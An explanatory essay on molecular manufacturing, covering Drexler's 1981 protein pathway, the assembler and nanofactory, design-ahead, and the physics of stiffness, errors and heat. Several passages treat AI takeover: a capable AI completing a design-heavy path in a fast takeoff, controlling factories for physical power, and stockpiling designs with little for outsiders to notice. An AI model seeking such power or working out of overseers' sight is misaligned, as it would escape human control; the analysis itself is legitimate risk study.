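# Nanotechnology as a route to rapid capability gain: building up from existing tools and the role of design intelligence

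## What molecular manufacturing is and what reaching it by steps means

Molecular manufacturing is the proposed use of programmable molecular machinery to make atomically precise products in useful quantities. "Atomically precise" means that every atom sits in its planned place, with the right bonds. The American engineer Eric Drexler has developed the idea since 1981, but nobody has yet built such a system. He described how it would work to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that was studying the subject. According to the foundation's notes, *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), the machinery would take in cheap, simple molecules of common elements such as carbon, nitrogen and silicon. Arrays of tiny devices would guide these molecules until they bonded where a data file specified.

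Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* introduced the assembler, a molecular machine that builds by positioning reactive molecules. His later design, the nanofactory, uses fixed arrays of molecular machines that work like stations on a production line, and larger devices join their output into products large enough to see. Most detailed proposals aim to make diamondoid, a family of stiff, densely bonded materials similar to diamond.

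A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and the bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is about 0.15 nanometres long. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997) sketched a molecular robotic arm 100 nanometres long, made of a few million atoms. Eighty of those arms laid end to end would reach across one red blood cell.

Much of what is now called "nanotechnology" is not molecular manufacturing. Carbon nanotubes, for example, are nanomaterials. They have very fine structure, but they grow in bulk, and nobody can change how their atoms are arranged by editing a file. A June 2015 Open Philanthropy review left nanotubes out of that category because they do not allow programmable manufacturing of large structures.

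Chip-making is programmable, but it works from the top down. A factory projects a pattern of light onto a coated silicon wafer and etches away what the pattern leaves exposed. According to the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in an official review of American nanotechnology research, a 40-nanometre transistor part could vary by a few nanometres, or about a dozen silicon atoms. Features have shrunk since, but light and etchant still act on many atoms at once.

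Ordinary chemistry comes closer, because every molecule of a pure drug has the same atoms in the same places. But a chemist working in solution can't choose where a reaction happens. Heat knocks the molecules together at random, and if a large molecule has a hundred identical sites, all hundred are about equally likely to react.

### Self-assembly, positional assembly and the ribosome

In self-assembly, molecules collide at random, and combinations that fit well last longer than those that fit badly. A good fit might match a bump on one molecule with a hollow on another, or a positive charge with a negative one. The molecules' shapes and charges determine what gets built, so nobody has to steer them into place.

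The weakness is that errors accumulate. Yield is the share of attempts at one operation that give the intended result. If each of *n* operations has yield *y* and nothing repairs the mistakes, the chance of a flawless product is *yⁿ*. Chemists regard 99% as a very good yield, but at that yield only 37% of products are flawless after a hundred operations, and about one in 23,000 after a thousand. The National Research Council's committee said more generally that at some level of complexity, simple self-assembly stops producing anything usable. Manufacturers get around this problem by removing bad parts between stages.

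Positional assembly means holding a part at a chosen place so that it can react only there. Mechanosynthesis is positional assembly in which mechanical motion makes or breaks the bond. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, define it as positioning and orienting chemical species in three dimensions so that bonds form without help from heat, light or electronic excitation. Everything at this scale vibrates with heat, and an arm that wanders by more than a bond length will hit the neighbouring site. A stiffer arm wanders less, so the proposals favour diamond, the stiffest material available.

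The ribosome, found in all living cells, is a programmable machine that makes atomically precise products. In bacteria it consists of about 55 proteins and several strands of RNA. It moves along a copy of a gene, and each group of three chemical letters determines which amino acid it adds next to a growing chain. Each addition takes tens of milliseconds, and perhaps one in 10,000 is wrong, so about 97% of chains of 300 amino acids have no errors. The ribosome shows that molecular machines can follow coded instructions, do so reliably despite thermal motion, and multiply, since cells use ribosomes to make the proteins of new ribosomes.

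The example of biology leaves much open. A ribosome adds links to a one-dimensional chain, which then gets its three-dimensional shape by self-assembly, all in water. The products are mostly soft, and no known organism builds a dry, densely bonded solid by placing its atoms one after another. In the exchange of letters introduced by Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, the chemist Richard Smalley wrote that biology "can't make a crystal of silicon, or steel, or copper". Drexler had already answered this kind of point in his first paper on the subject, Drexler (1981), *Molecular engineering*, which argued that evolution reaches only what small steps can reach and noted that organisms have no graphite composites either. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks something must be impossible because nature hasn't made it. But it doesn't show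 that the stiff, dry machines would work, and nature has no example of them.

### Proteins, probes and reactive sites

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. In water the chain folds up because some stretches attract each other and others repel water. The folded shape largely determines what the protein can do, including which molecules fit against it, which reactions it speeds up, and whether it could serve as a strut or a motor. Proteins generally fold to their lowest-energy state, as the biochemist David Baker explained in a 2020 interview, *Protein designer David Baker*. This leaves a builder with little manufacturing work, because a cell will make almost any sequence written into its DNA and the shape follows from the sequence. Choosing the sequence is the hard part. A chain of only 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, about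 10¹³⁰, and the right fold is usually only slightly lower in energy than the wrong ones.

The scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer of IBM introduced in 1981, handles matter at the same scale with a single needle. When the needle's tip, which ideally ends in one atom, comes within about one nanometre of a conducting surface, a small current flows across the gap through a quantum effect called tunnelling. The current falls roughly tenfold for every extra 0.1 nanometres, so it can be used to measure distance very precisely. As TU Wien's *The Scanning Tunneling Microscope* describes, the tip sits on a piezoelectric tube, which moves by minute amounts when a voltage is applied. As the tip sweeps across the surface, a control circuit raises and lowers it to keep the current constant, and these movements are recorded to produce an image. The tip can also move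 atoms. IBM scientists used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel, at four degrees above absolute zero. Only a weak attraction held the xenon to the metal.

A solid that holds together needs covalent bonds, in which two atoms share a pair of electrons. A radical is a molecule with an unpaired electron, and it will bond with almost anything that can supply a partner for that electron. A dangling bond is the equivalent on a solid, where a surface atom lacks a neighbour and so has an unpaired electron. A layer of hydrogen atoms can bond to all these sites on diamond or silicon and leave the surface inert. Removing one hydrogen atom then creates a single reactive spot in a known position.

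Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, calculated how motion alone can remove a hydrogen atom from a chosen site on silicon. They considered a molecule ending in a carbon radical, positioned opposite the hydrogen. Moving the hydrogen to the carbon releases about 2 electronvolts, but at a larger separation it must first overcome an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts, nearly fifty times the typical thermal energy at room temperature. As the two sides approach, the barrier shrinks and then disappears. The hydrogen moves to the carbon, and the tool retracts, leaving a dangling bond at the chosen site.

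### Bootstrapping as a chain of four needs

The obvious tool for building a molecular robotic arm is another such arm, which MIT Technology Review called a chicken-and-egg problem. The proposed solution is bootstrapping, which means using today's tools to make better tools, then using those to make the next, until the goal is achievable. This process has four requirements.

Reaching molecular manufacturing by steps requires a first tool. Open Philanthropy distinguishes a "soft" pathway, which starts from self-assembling biological molecules such as proteins and DNA, from a "hard" pathway, which starts from scanning probe instruments such as the scanning tunneling microscope. Drexler prefers the soft pathway, while Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, was more enthusiastic about the hard one. The first architecture in Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop report, *Molecular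 Manufacturing Architectures Report*, is a "molecular printer", one version of which would position molecular blocks.

The tool must then make a product better than itself. The xenon letters were a remarkable product of an STM, but they were of no use for making a better one. Chemistry helps a crude tool make a more precise product, because atoms of one kind are practically interchangeable and bonds form at definite lengths. In Drexler's idea for a first printer, the head would move in steps of about a nanometre, and the printer's parts would be too floppy to aim a small molecule. Instead, the head would uncover a reactive site on a surface, and a building block drifting in the surrounding water would bind there. If the blocks are several nanometres wide, a slightly misplaced head still uncovers the right site, and the block settles into exact position by itself. Larger blocks also require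 fewer operations, so each operation can fail more often without ruining the result.

Somebody must also be able to turn that better product into the next tool. A stiffer material is not enough, because a machine also needs moving parts, a drive and a way to receive instructions. The move from wet to dry machinery shows how difficult this step can be. In water, parts drift around and turn to every possible angle without the designer having to plan it, whereas a dry factory needs mechanisms to move and turn them. Drexler suggests keeping the solvent for as long as possible and going through an intermediate stage in which machinery positions each part but random motion still orients it. Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, told Open Philanthropy that he doubted whether soft systems could lead to hard ones at all. If he is right, this route fails at the move to hard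 machinery, however good the designed proteins become.

Finally, the tools have to multiply. One gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. A single device placing a million atoms a second, the cautious rate Drexler used in the 2015 conversation, would need about 1.6 billion years to place them. Fifty doublings turn one device into about 10¹⁵ devices, which would need less than a minute. If each doubling took a day, the expansion would take fifty days, provided that materials, energy and cooling kept up. Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, treats this "exponential" manufacturing as a separate milestone from the basic ability to build anything.

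In a single breakthrough, someone would synthesise a general-purpose assembler outright, and only production would remain. Much of bootstrapping's appeal is that it needs no such leap, because each generation of tools only has to improve on the one before. But every generation has to work, and each needs its own rounds of building and testing, in which people or machines make a design, measure it and correct it.

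### A path, and how much of it is design

How fast anyone could reach molecular manufacturing depends on whether a path to it exists from present tools and how much of that path consists of design work.

The National Research Council's committee declined to judge whether a path exists. It found the theoretical arguments hard to evaluate because experiments had not demonstrated many of the key concepts, and it pointed out that one can calculate that a structure would be stable without knowing how to build it. Nine years later Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus either way.

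Design intelligence is the ability, human or artificial, to specify molecules, machines and procedures that work when built. In Drexler's view, the soft, self-assembling systems early in the route are difficult to design but relatively simple to fabricate, while the hard systems later in the route are simple to design but cannot yet be fabricated. In a later essay, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he expects design to be the bottleneck again in the generations after protein engineering, with AI setting the pace. According to a 2026 review, *Understanding the strengths and limitations of recombinant protein studies*, AI can now produce large numbers of designs for several kinds of protein, and the limiting step has moved from computation to experimental characterization, which means making the molecules and finding out what they do. This complicates Drexler's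 forecast because the soft pathway begins with proteins, although the review does not cover nanofactories.

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to overwhelming capability within days, weeks or months. If a path to molecular manufacturing exists and consists mostly of design, a very capable AI might complete it in that time and gain enough physical power for a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to prevail over all others. If the path consists mostly of experiments and construction, the AI would have to wait for each generation of tools to be built and tested, and people would have more time to notice and respond.

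## The 1981 proposal: designed proteins as the first tool

The soft pathway goes back to a four-page paper that Drexler published in September 1981, while he was at MIT's Space Systems Laboratory. The physicist Richard Feynman had suggested in 1959 that ordinary machines could build smaller machines, which could build still smaller ones, down to the scale of molecules. Drexler wanted to start with molecules instead, using the tools of biology, so that engineers would never have to shrink anything. Living cells already contain machines with every atom in place, and by 1981 biologists could write an artificial gene and get a bacterium to make the protein it coded for.

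Drexler proposed that engineers would first learn to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes, then combine these proteins into machines that hold reactive molecules in exact positions, and finally use those machines to build a second generation out of tougher materials. He argued by analogy with things that nature or industry had already done, not by mathematical proof. He compared this to judging that someone could make a clock out of zirconium, which most people would believe without seeing a drawing. The comparison is too generous to some of the stages, because a clock is already a familiar machine and nobody in 1981 was familiar with programmable machines made of protein.

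He gave no dates, and warned twice that it would be foolish to play down the time and effort involved.

### Designing a fold and predicting one

Drexler thought that designing a new protein was a different problem from working out a natural protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and that design might be easier. The distinction mattered because chemists in 1981 could not work out those shapes, which looked like a good reason to think that design would have to wait.

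Natural selection requires a protein to fold reliably and to last long enough to be useful to the cell. It does not favor extra stability beyond that, or folds that a chemist could easily predict. Random mutations seldom make a fold more stable, and selection removes the harmful ones only once the protein starts to fail. Natural proteins therefore drift until they are barely stable enough to work, and they stay that way. Someone trying to predict their shapes has to work with the sequences that evolved, but a designer can choose sequences whose folds are easy to predict and much more stable than necessary.

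Drexler supported this with a count. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences. If only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ of them folded predictably, there would still be 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. Drexler picked the fraction for illustration, and even if it is right, the count doesn't show how to find a sequence that folds predictably. At odds of one in 10⁷⁰⁰, random trying would never succeed. The search is possible because designers have rules for where to look: burying the amino acids that repel water, placing opposite charges where they will attract each other, and pinning parts of the chain together with bonds between sulphur atoms. Experiments would have to show how well those rules worked.

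In a 1988 note on his own predictions, Drexler pointed to alpha-4, a small protein that the biochemists Lynne Regan and William DeGrado had designed from first principles. The general problem of predicting how proteins fold was still unsolved, so design had come first. Alpha-4 was also far more stable than it needed to be. Unfolding it took 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of similar size.

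The odds of finding a protein unfolded fall exponentially as this energy rises. At room temperature, 4 kilocalories per mole leaves about one molecule in 850 unfolded at any moment, 9 leaves about one in four million, and 22 leaves about one in 10¹⁶. A wide margin also allows for errors in the designer's calculations. If an energy estimate is wrong by 5 kilocalories per mole, a protein with a margin of 4 may not fold at all, while alpha-4 would hardly be affected.

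Alpha-4 was a simple test, though, because a four-helix bundle is about as regular as a protein gets. Early designs of this kind were very stable and had roughly the intended shape, but DeGrado's group later found that their interiors tended to be loosely packed and kept shifting. A part that must hold a reactive molecule to within a fraction of a bond length needs a more precise structure.

The later record supports Drexler on the order of events. Designers were making small new proteins decades before DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could accurately predict the structures of most natural ones in 2020. But design became much more powerful after that, partly by using the same machine-learning methods, so design and prediction were more closely connected than his argument implied.

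If protein design proved intractable, Drexler's fallback was to find another chain molecule that coils predictably and build with that. DNA turned out to be a good candidate. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a twentieth-anniversary edition of his book, Drexler (2006) reported that people could design and make a folded DNA structure of a million atoms in one working day.

### From parts to machines

To show that designed proteins could serve as the parts of a machine, Drexler listed the components of ordinary machinery and named a molecular counterpart for each. The table gives about half of his list.

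| Ordinary component | Its job | Counterpart named by Drexler |
|---|---|---|
| Strut or beam | Holds positions | Microtubules, stiff protein tubes inside cells |
| Cable | Carries tension | Collagen |
| Bearing | Lets a part turn | A single bond between two atoms |
| Motor | Turns a shaft | The rotary motor that drives a bacterium's tail |
| Clamp | Holds a workpiece | The binding pocket of an enzyme |
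| Tool | Alters a workpiece | Reactive groups of atoms, metal complexes |
| Conveyor belt | Moves components | RNA passing through a ribosome (a "partial analog") |
| Control system | Stores and reads programs | The genetic system |

Some of these are strong for their size. Drexler estimated that a single-bond bearing could support about a billionth of a newton, which is a few hundred times the pull of one molecule of myosin, the motor protein in muscle.

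The list shows that every function a machine needs is possible at this scale, but it is much weaker evidence that the parts can be connected. The bacterial motor sits in a cell membrane and runs on a flow of hydrogen ions across it, so an engineer can't just detach it and fix it to a microtubule. Each natural part evolved to fit its own neighbours, and most would have to be redesigned, which requires protein design. Drexler's best evidence that parts could be assembled was the ribosome, whose components will come together by themselves in a test tube. If something that complicated can self-assemble, the first machines don't need another machine to put them together.

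From this he inferred that molecular manipulators were feasible and could place their tools with atomic precision, because thermal vibrations in typical structures are a modest fraction of the distance between atoms. That is true of an atom relative to its neighbours inside a structure, but not necessarily of the end of a long arm, where the small movements add up.

A rough calculation shows how much the material matters. Take a solid rod 100 nanometres long and 30 nanometres thick, fixed at one end. If it is as stiff as a typical protein filament (about 2 gigapascals), its tip will stray by around 0.13 nanometres at room temperature. Along any given sideways axis, the tip would be off by more than the length of a carbon-carbon bond about a quarter of the time. The same rod in diamond, which is roughly 500 times stiffer, would stray by 0.006 nanometres. A real protein arm would stray further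 than the solid protein rod, because its joints would be softer than its parts.

So the first generation probably couldn't work like a factory robot, because a long arm would wobble, but it could work like an enzyme, which grips both reactants in a close-fitting pocket. Much of the 1981 paper describes such machines. They would hold molecules in the best relative positions while straining the bonds between them, and could pick out one of many identical sites by position alone.

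Errors are a separate worry, since a single misplaced atom might ruin a part. Drexler noted that some cells copy DNA with about one error in 10¹¹ letters by checking their work. With checking, the final error rate is roughly the raw error rate multiplied by the share of errors the check misses. If a machine makes one mistake in 10,000 operations, as a ribosome does, and the check misses one mistake in 1,000, then one operation in ten million leaves a lasting error. A product that took a million operations would be flawless about 90% of the time, whereas without the check the chance would be effectively zero.

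This is a good answer to compounding errors, provided that something can do the checking. The machinery that copies DNA can check the new strand against the original beside it, because a wrong letter fits badly. A machine building a solid from a data file has no original to compare against, so it would need some way to inspect each atom before the next layer covers it. Drexler saw no physical principle that prevents this, and there doesn't seem to be one, but he didn't describe an instrument that could do it.

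### The second generation

Protein machines need water and moderate temperatures to work, and many of the most useful reactive molecules would attack the water or the machine before reaching the workpiece. Drexler therefore proposed using protein machines mainly to build their own replacements. These would be compact structures with strong bonds in all three dimensions, able to work in a vacuum or at extreme temperatures. They could use free radicals and could force molecules together with mechanical arms.

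Protein machines work only in water, but they would be used to build machines that work best without it. According to the paper, this is possible because organic chemists already make rigid, strained and fused structures in solution, and a machine that could direct each reaction to a chosen site would let them make much larger ones. Enzymes can also shield a reaction from the surrounding water inside a pocket. Both points are correct, and they make it plausible that protein machines could produce stiff parts. However, the paper has almost nothing on the further step of producing a complete working mechanism from those parts and getting it out of the water in one piece.

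Drexler wrote that anyone who denied the route must believe that protein design will stay infeasible indefinitely, that complex machines cannot be made of proteins, or that protein machines cannot build second-generation machines. Protein design has since become feasible, which rules out the first objection. Richard Jones's doubt about getting from soft systems to hard ones is a version of the third, which is still unresolved.

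He added that an argument against any of the steps would seem to need some general principle that rules out success. This standard favors his proposal by putting the burden of proof on critics. Many engineering projects fail without breaking a law of nature, because yields are a little too low or a part wears out a little too soon. The lack of a known barrier is a reason to take the route seriously, but it isn't evidence that the route is short.

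### The assembler in *Engines of Creation*

Five years later, in *Engines of Creation*, Drexler named the second-generation machine the assembler and described in more detail how it could be built. An early protein machine might add carbon atoms layer upon layer to a small spot, forming a diamond fibre more than fifty times as strong as the same weight of aluminium. Later, programmable protein machines would build small solid objects of metal, ceramic or diamond, and eventually assemblers.

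He thought each step would make the next one achievable and would also pay for itself. Aerospace companies, for example, would order the diamond fibre by the ton. If that were right, nobody would have to fund all the steps in advance or even intend to reach the last one. He expected the results to "sweep the world within ten to fifty years", that is, between 1996 and 2036. Forty of those fifty years have passed, and nobody has built an assembler.

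He wrote that assemblers could build almost anything that people can design, "including more assemblers". Self-copying differs from building something new because it needs only the instructions for a machine that already exists. The number of machines then grows exponentially until something runs short. The book gives an example of that limit from biology. When Sol Spiegelman let a viral enzyme copy RNA in a test tube, the number of copies doubled repeatedly until every enzyme molecule was in use, then grew more slowly, and stopped growing when the raw materials ran out.

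Building a better assembler, unlike copying an existing one, requires a new design. Drexler had already noted in 1981 that automated molecular production could push labour costs towards zero, even for making more production equipment. Once copying was automated, manufacturing would no longer be the slow step, and progress would depend on how quickly people or machines could produce working designs.

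### Design-ahead

Engineers could finish some of those designs before the first assembler exists to build them, an approach Drexler called design-ahead. This would be odd in most industries, where engineers want a prototype as soon as possible. It makes more sense for stiff molecular machinery because chemists know the lengths and strengths of the relevant bonds, and a computer can calculate whether a proposed gear would hold together and turn, even if nobody can make one.

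Design-ahead can make gradual progress look like a jump. Suppose a path has ten generations of tools, each taking three years to design and two months to build and get working. A group that designs each generation only after finishing the last will need nearly 32 years. If the group instead completes all ten designs while waiting for one missing tool, it will need only 20 months after that tool arrives. The total work is the same, but most of it was done earlier on paper, where it gave nobody any new physical power and outsiders had little to notice.

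The numbers are invented, but the effect holds as long as design takes up most of the time. The effect also means that whoever gets the missing tool first may not gain much from it if somebody else has a better stock of designs. An AI could build such a stock in weeks instead of decades, and without a laboratory.

Charles Babbage designed his second Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator, in the late 1840s but never built it. The Science Museum in London finished building the calculating part from his drawings in 1991, and it worked, though the builders first had to correct several mistakes in the drawings. Babbage was working with gears and levers, whose behaviour engineers understood very well, whereas a stock of molecular designs drawn up in advance would rest on much less experience.

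Errors compound across untested designs just as they do in manufacturing without repair. If each of twenty designs has a 90% chance of working the first time, and all twenty have to work, the chance that none needs correction is about 12%. Designers can improve the odds by leaving wide margins, as with alpha-4, or by preparing several alternatives for each part, but alternatives help only when their faults are independent. If every design is based on the same slightly wrong model of how two surfaces slide past each other, they may all fail together, and further design work using that model would not reveal the error.

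A stock of designs also assumes a particular tool. If the designs call for a machine that can place carbon at any angle, but the first real machine can only place it from above, much of the stock is useless until somebody reworks it.

According to Drexler, the National Research Council's 2006 review found that such things as error rates and speed of operation "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". He welcomed the review as a competent judgement after twenty years of confusion, and saw the finding as progress, which it was compared with the earlier dismissals. But if nobody can predict performance with confidence, nobody can know which of the waiting designs will work. A failed design need not end the project, but it requires another round of building and testing, which delays the jump in capability.

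### How fast would the engineers run?

*Engines of Creation* also contains the original claim about AI-run engineering. Drexler expected computer-aided design to gradually develop into systems that could do engineering without human help, and he estimated that an advanced system would work about a million times as fast as a human engineer. At that speed, it would do about 450 years of continuous thinking in four hours. Elsewhere in the book, he gives the same ratio for signals, saying that copper wires carry them about a million times faster than nerves do.

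The million-fold engineer runs on hardware that only assemblers can make, so in *Engines of Creation* the fast computers come after the breakthrough. Drexler thought that electronic nanocomputers would be thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands, of times faster than the microcomputers of the 1980s. Even a purely mechanical nanocomputer would be fast. Its signals would move 100,000 times more slowly than electrical ones but travel only a millionth as far, so they would arrive in a tenth of the time.

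For the years before the first assembler, he claimed only that advances in computer-aided design would speed progress toward it. The million-fold figure applies to a later loop, in which assemblers build faster computers and the computers design better assemblers. It therefore can't support the argument that an AI would get quickly from proteins to the first assembler.

Ordinary chip-making has supplied some of the speed that Drexler expected to come from assemblers. He estimated in 2006 that computer power had grown 10,000-fold in the twenty years since the book. An AI could therefore design very quickly before any assembler exists. But the ratio of computer to brain signal speeds is a weak guide to how fast engineering would go. A computer that runs a million times faster than a brain is a million times faster at engineering only if its software is as good as an engineer and it never has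 to wait for a measurement.

### What Drexler withdrew, and what he kept

Drexler's 1986 book described assemblers as free-standing machines that could copy themselves, and it warned of "grey goo", a runaway swarm of replicators that consumes the world. Science fiction, films and video games then spread a cruder version, in which such machines would inevitably get out of control. Drexler later said he had explained why sensible designs would be harmless, since they would depend on specially prepared materials. But he came to see the whole approach as a mistake because further study showed it to be "needlessly complex and inefficient". A small machine that has to carry everything it needs to copy itself is poorly suited to making other things.

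Drexler replaced the assembler with the nanofactory and its fixed arrays of machines. Foresight Institute's *Atomically precise manufacturing as the future of nanotechnology* dates the change to 1992 at the latest, when Drexler published *Nanosystems*, a technical book with a worked example of a manufacturing system. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper collecting the arguments for factories and against assemblers. Drexler still accepted that runaway replicators were physically possible, but he argued that nobody could build them with existing tools and that manufacturing didn't require them.

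Critics have often attached the phrase "universal assembler" to Drexler. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that it occurs in his 1986 book only as a section heading. They also quote a note at the back, where he wrote that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". Their defence is accurate, but under that heading Drexler describes assemblers bonding atoms "in virtually any stable pattern", which is close to universal, and most readers will have remembered that rather than the note. The qualification in the note is important because a stable structure can still be impossible to build if some half-finished stage falls apart or leaves no room for the tool.

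By 2006 Drexler had also revised his plan for the first generation and no longer expected proteins to do everything. DNA would provide large, precise frameworks, designed proteins would bind at chosen points on them, and the proteins would hold stiffer or electrically active components. According to Open Philanthropy, he also came to distinguish atomically precise manufacturing from "molecular nanotechnology", the older and looser term, and considers the evidence for the former stronger.

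Production capacity could still grow exponentially without free-roaming replicators. Drexler wrote in 2006 that a 10-kilogram factory could turn out 10 kilograms of products in hours or less. If those products can include the parts of another factory, the number of factories could double within hours. A factory stays where its owner puts it and makes what its owner specifies, so the main risk becomes deliberate misuse, as Foresight Institute also concluded, rather than an accident in which machines escape. For an AI seeking physical power, a factory under its control would be at least as useful as a swarm of replicators.

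## The diamondoid factory of 1992: its physics and how it would multiply

Most of the technical case for the nanofactory is in Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*, which built on his 1991 MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*. Unlike *Engines of Creation*, which described assemblers in words, *Nanosystems* uses equations. The first eight chapters deal mostly with the physics of very small parts, including heat, friction, radiation damage and chemical reactions. The next six apply that physics to bearings, gears, motors, pumps and mechanical computers, and then to a complete factory. Only the last two discuss how anyone might build the first such system with existing tools.

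Drexler wanted to show that at least one design would work, so he kept to devices he could analyse. His computers use sliding rods, for example, because quantum effects make very small electronics hard to model. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, notes approvingly that Drexler would rather reject a device that might work than accept one that might not. That policy gives some protection against errors in the effects that his models include, but none against effects that they leave out.

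### Stiffness and thermal error

An arm that holds a molecule behaves like a spring. If something moves its tip aside by a distance *x*, the tip pushes back with a force *kₛx*, where *kₛ* is the arm's stiffness, and the bent arm stores an energy of ½*kₛx*². Heat keeps the tip moving. On average it supplies an energy of ½*kT* along any one direction, where *T* is the temperature above absolute zero and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Setting the two energies equal gives the typical distance σ by which the tip strays:

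σ = √(*kT*/*kₛ*)

At 300 K, roughly room temperature, *kT* is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A tip with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre therefore strays by about 0.02 nanometres. At 0.1 newtons per metre it strays by about 0.2 nanometres, more than the length of a carbon-carbon bond.

A tenfold increase in σ raises the error rate far more than tenfold. Neighbouring sites on a diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart. Suppose a tool reacts at the wrong site whenever it strays more than halfway to the next one on either side. At a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, that happens about once in 1.7 billion placements. At 5, it happens about once in 80,000, and at 0.1, more than half of all placements go wrong. The surface also exerts forces on a real tool, so these figures are rough, but errors fall exponentially as stiffness rises.

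This is why soft first tools are such a handicap. Designers can partly compensate by making an arm short and thick, because a rod's stiffness rises with the fourth power of its thickness and falls with the cube of its length. But to match a diamond rod 100 nanometres long and 30 nanometres thick, whose tip stiffness is about 120 newtons per metre, a protein rod of the same length would have to be about 140 nanometres thick. It would then be thicker than it is long, and so no longer an arm.

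Cooling helps too. At four degrees above absolute zero, a tip with a stiffness of only 0.1 newtons per metre would stray by about 0.02 nanometres, as little as the stiff tip does at room temperature. Protein machines can't be cooled this far because they need liquid water.

### From dissolved molecules to a finished object

The factory in *Nanosystems* takes in small organic molecules from a solution. Its tools would react with water and air, so the machinery has to bring only the right molecules into a vacuum. Drexler proposed binding pockets for this, each shaped to fit one kind of molecule. A pocket picks up a molecule on the liquid side of a wall and carries it to the vacuum side, where a rod pushes it out. No pocket is perfectly selective, so several work in series. If one unwanted molecule in a thousand got past each pocket, five in a row would let through only one in 10¹⁵.

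Belts then carry the molecules into what Drexler called mills. At each station, rollers press a molecule on one belt against a growing part on another until a bond forms. The pressure gets the reaction over its energy barrier, as heat would in a flask. Every reactive group follows a fixed path and should touch only its intended partner. Chemists disputed whether anyone could steer reactions this way. Experimenters have since moved single atoms by mechanical force, but nobody has built a mill.

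A mill station repeats one operation, so it needs no computer to direct it, but a mill can make only the part it was built for. In Drexler's design, mills make a range of standard building blocks, and robotic arms take over assembly once the blocks are one micrometre wide. A product file would therefore mostly specify which standard blocks to use and where to put them. To make an unusual block, the factory could use an arm that adds small groups of atoms one at a time.

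The arms work by convergent assembly, in which small machines make parts that larger machines assemble into larger parts, and so on. Drexler gave the example of a car that robots assemble from a thousand pieces, each of which smaller robots have assembled from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on down to molecules. Ten such levels would be enough, because a thousand pieces stacked ten by ten by ten are ten times as wide as one piece. Ten levels therefore multiply the width by ten billion, from a fifth of a nanometre to two metres.

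According to Freitas and Merkle's summary, the factory would weigh about a kilogram and take about an hour to make a product of about one kilogram and 20 centimetres across. It would do this in ten stages, with larger machines working more slowly than small ones.

Placing 5 × 10²⁵ atoms in an hour depends on small machines handling their own weight very quickly. The robotic arm in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms, and Drexler expected it to perform about a million operations a second. If each operation adds one atom, the arm processes its own mass every four seconds. An hour is 900 times longer, which leaves a lot of room for walls, belts, computers and slower late stages. Rintamaki adds that the factory runs its parts at around a million cycles a second, although Drexler argues elsewhere in the book that some mechanisms could run a thousand times faster. Rintamaki also notes that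 Drexler then allowed a further factor of three as a safety margin.

These calculations concern a factory that Drexler described only in outline. He worked out the stiffness, drag and power of many components, and added up mass, throughput and heat for the whole factory. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, called the work "seminal and inspiring" but noted that the factory chapter leaves out the assembly operations, the robots that would perform them and the control of those robots. The chapter describes the physical layout only in general terms.

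Phoenix was also worried about the mills. Each station performs a single operation, so a factory needs a separate station for every different step in making every different part, and nobody had counted how many that would be. A change to one part might mean rebuilding the mill that makes it. Phoenix thought a set of mills able to make all its own parts might be possible but "large and difficult to design".

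Friction is another weak point. *Nanosystems* estimates several ways in which moving parts lose energy, such as sound waves scattering off the surfaces of a bearing. According to Rintamaki, later study of the mechanical computers found forms of friction that Drexler had not counted. Mark Friedenbach, commenting on the review, replied that those losses wouldn't apply to the motors and gearboxes. Rintamaki answered that nobody understands friction between such parts well enough to be sure, and that only experiments would settle it. He is right about the experiments, since nobody has been able to run these machines.

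### Errors and heat

Drexler expected mature systems to make about one error in 10¹⁵ operations, a rate a hundred billion times lower than a ribosome's. In the simple model of the straying tip, a stiffness of about 17 newtons per metre would achieve that, and a stubby diamond arm could be stiffer. So the physics of thermal misplacement supports the figure reasonably well, but stiffness can't prevent other errors, such as a tool arriving without its load or a reaction failing to happen.

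A diamond cube one micrometre wide contains about 180 billion atoms. At one error in 10¹⁵, only about one cube in 5,700 would have an atom out of place. At the ribosome's rate of one in 10,000, each cube would have about 18 million misplaced atoms. Even at one error in 10¹⁵, a one-kilogram product would contain about 50 billion misplaced atoms, so its designers would have to make sure that no single error mattered.

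A factory could also work with less accurate machines if it threw away bad parts before joining them. Freitas and Merkle cite an analysis which found that complex structures could then be built without high accuracy at any step. They also cite the physicist Tad Hogg's objection that a factory which discards too much will produce very little.

Rintamaki gives the factory's waste heat as about 1.1 kilowatts. Spread over the atoms in a kilogram, that is about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules each, or a seventh of the energy in one carbon-carbon bond. Placing a carbon atom means forming several bonds, so the machinery would have to recover most of the energy that the reactions release. A stiff enough mill could do that in principle. As a bond forms, it pulls the two sides together, and the drive can use that pull to help power another reaction. If the parts are too flexible, they snap together and the energy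 turns into heat.

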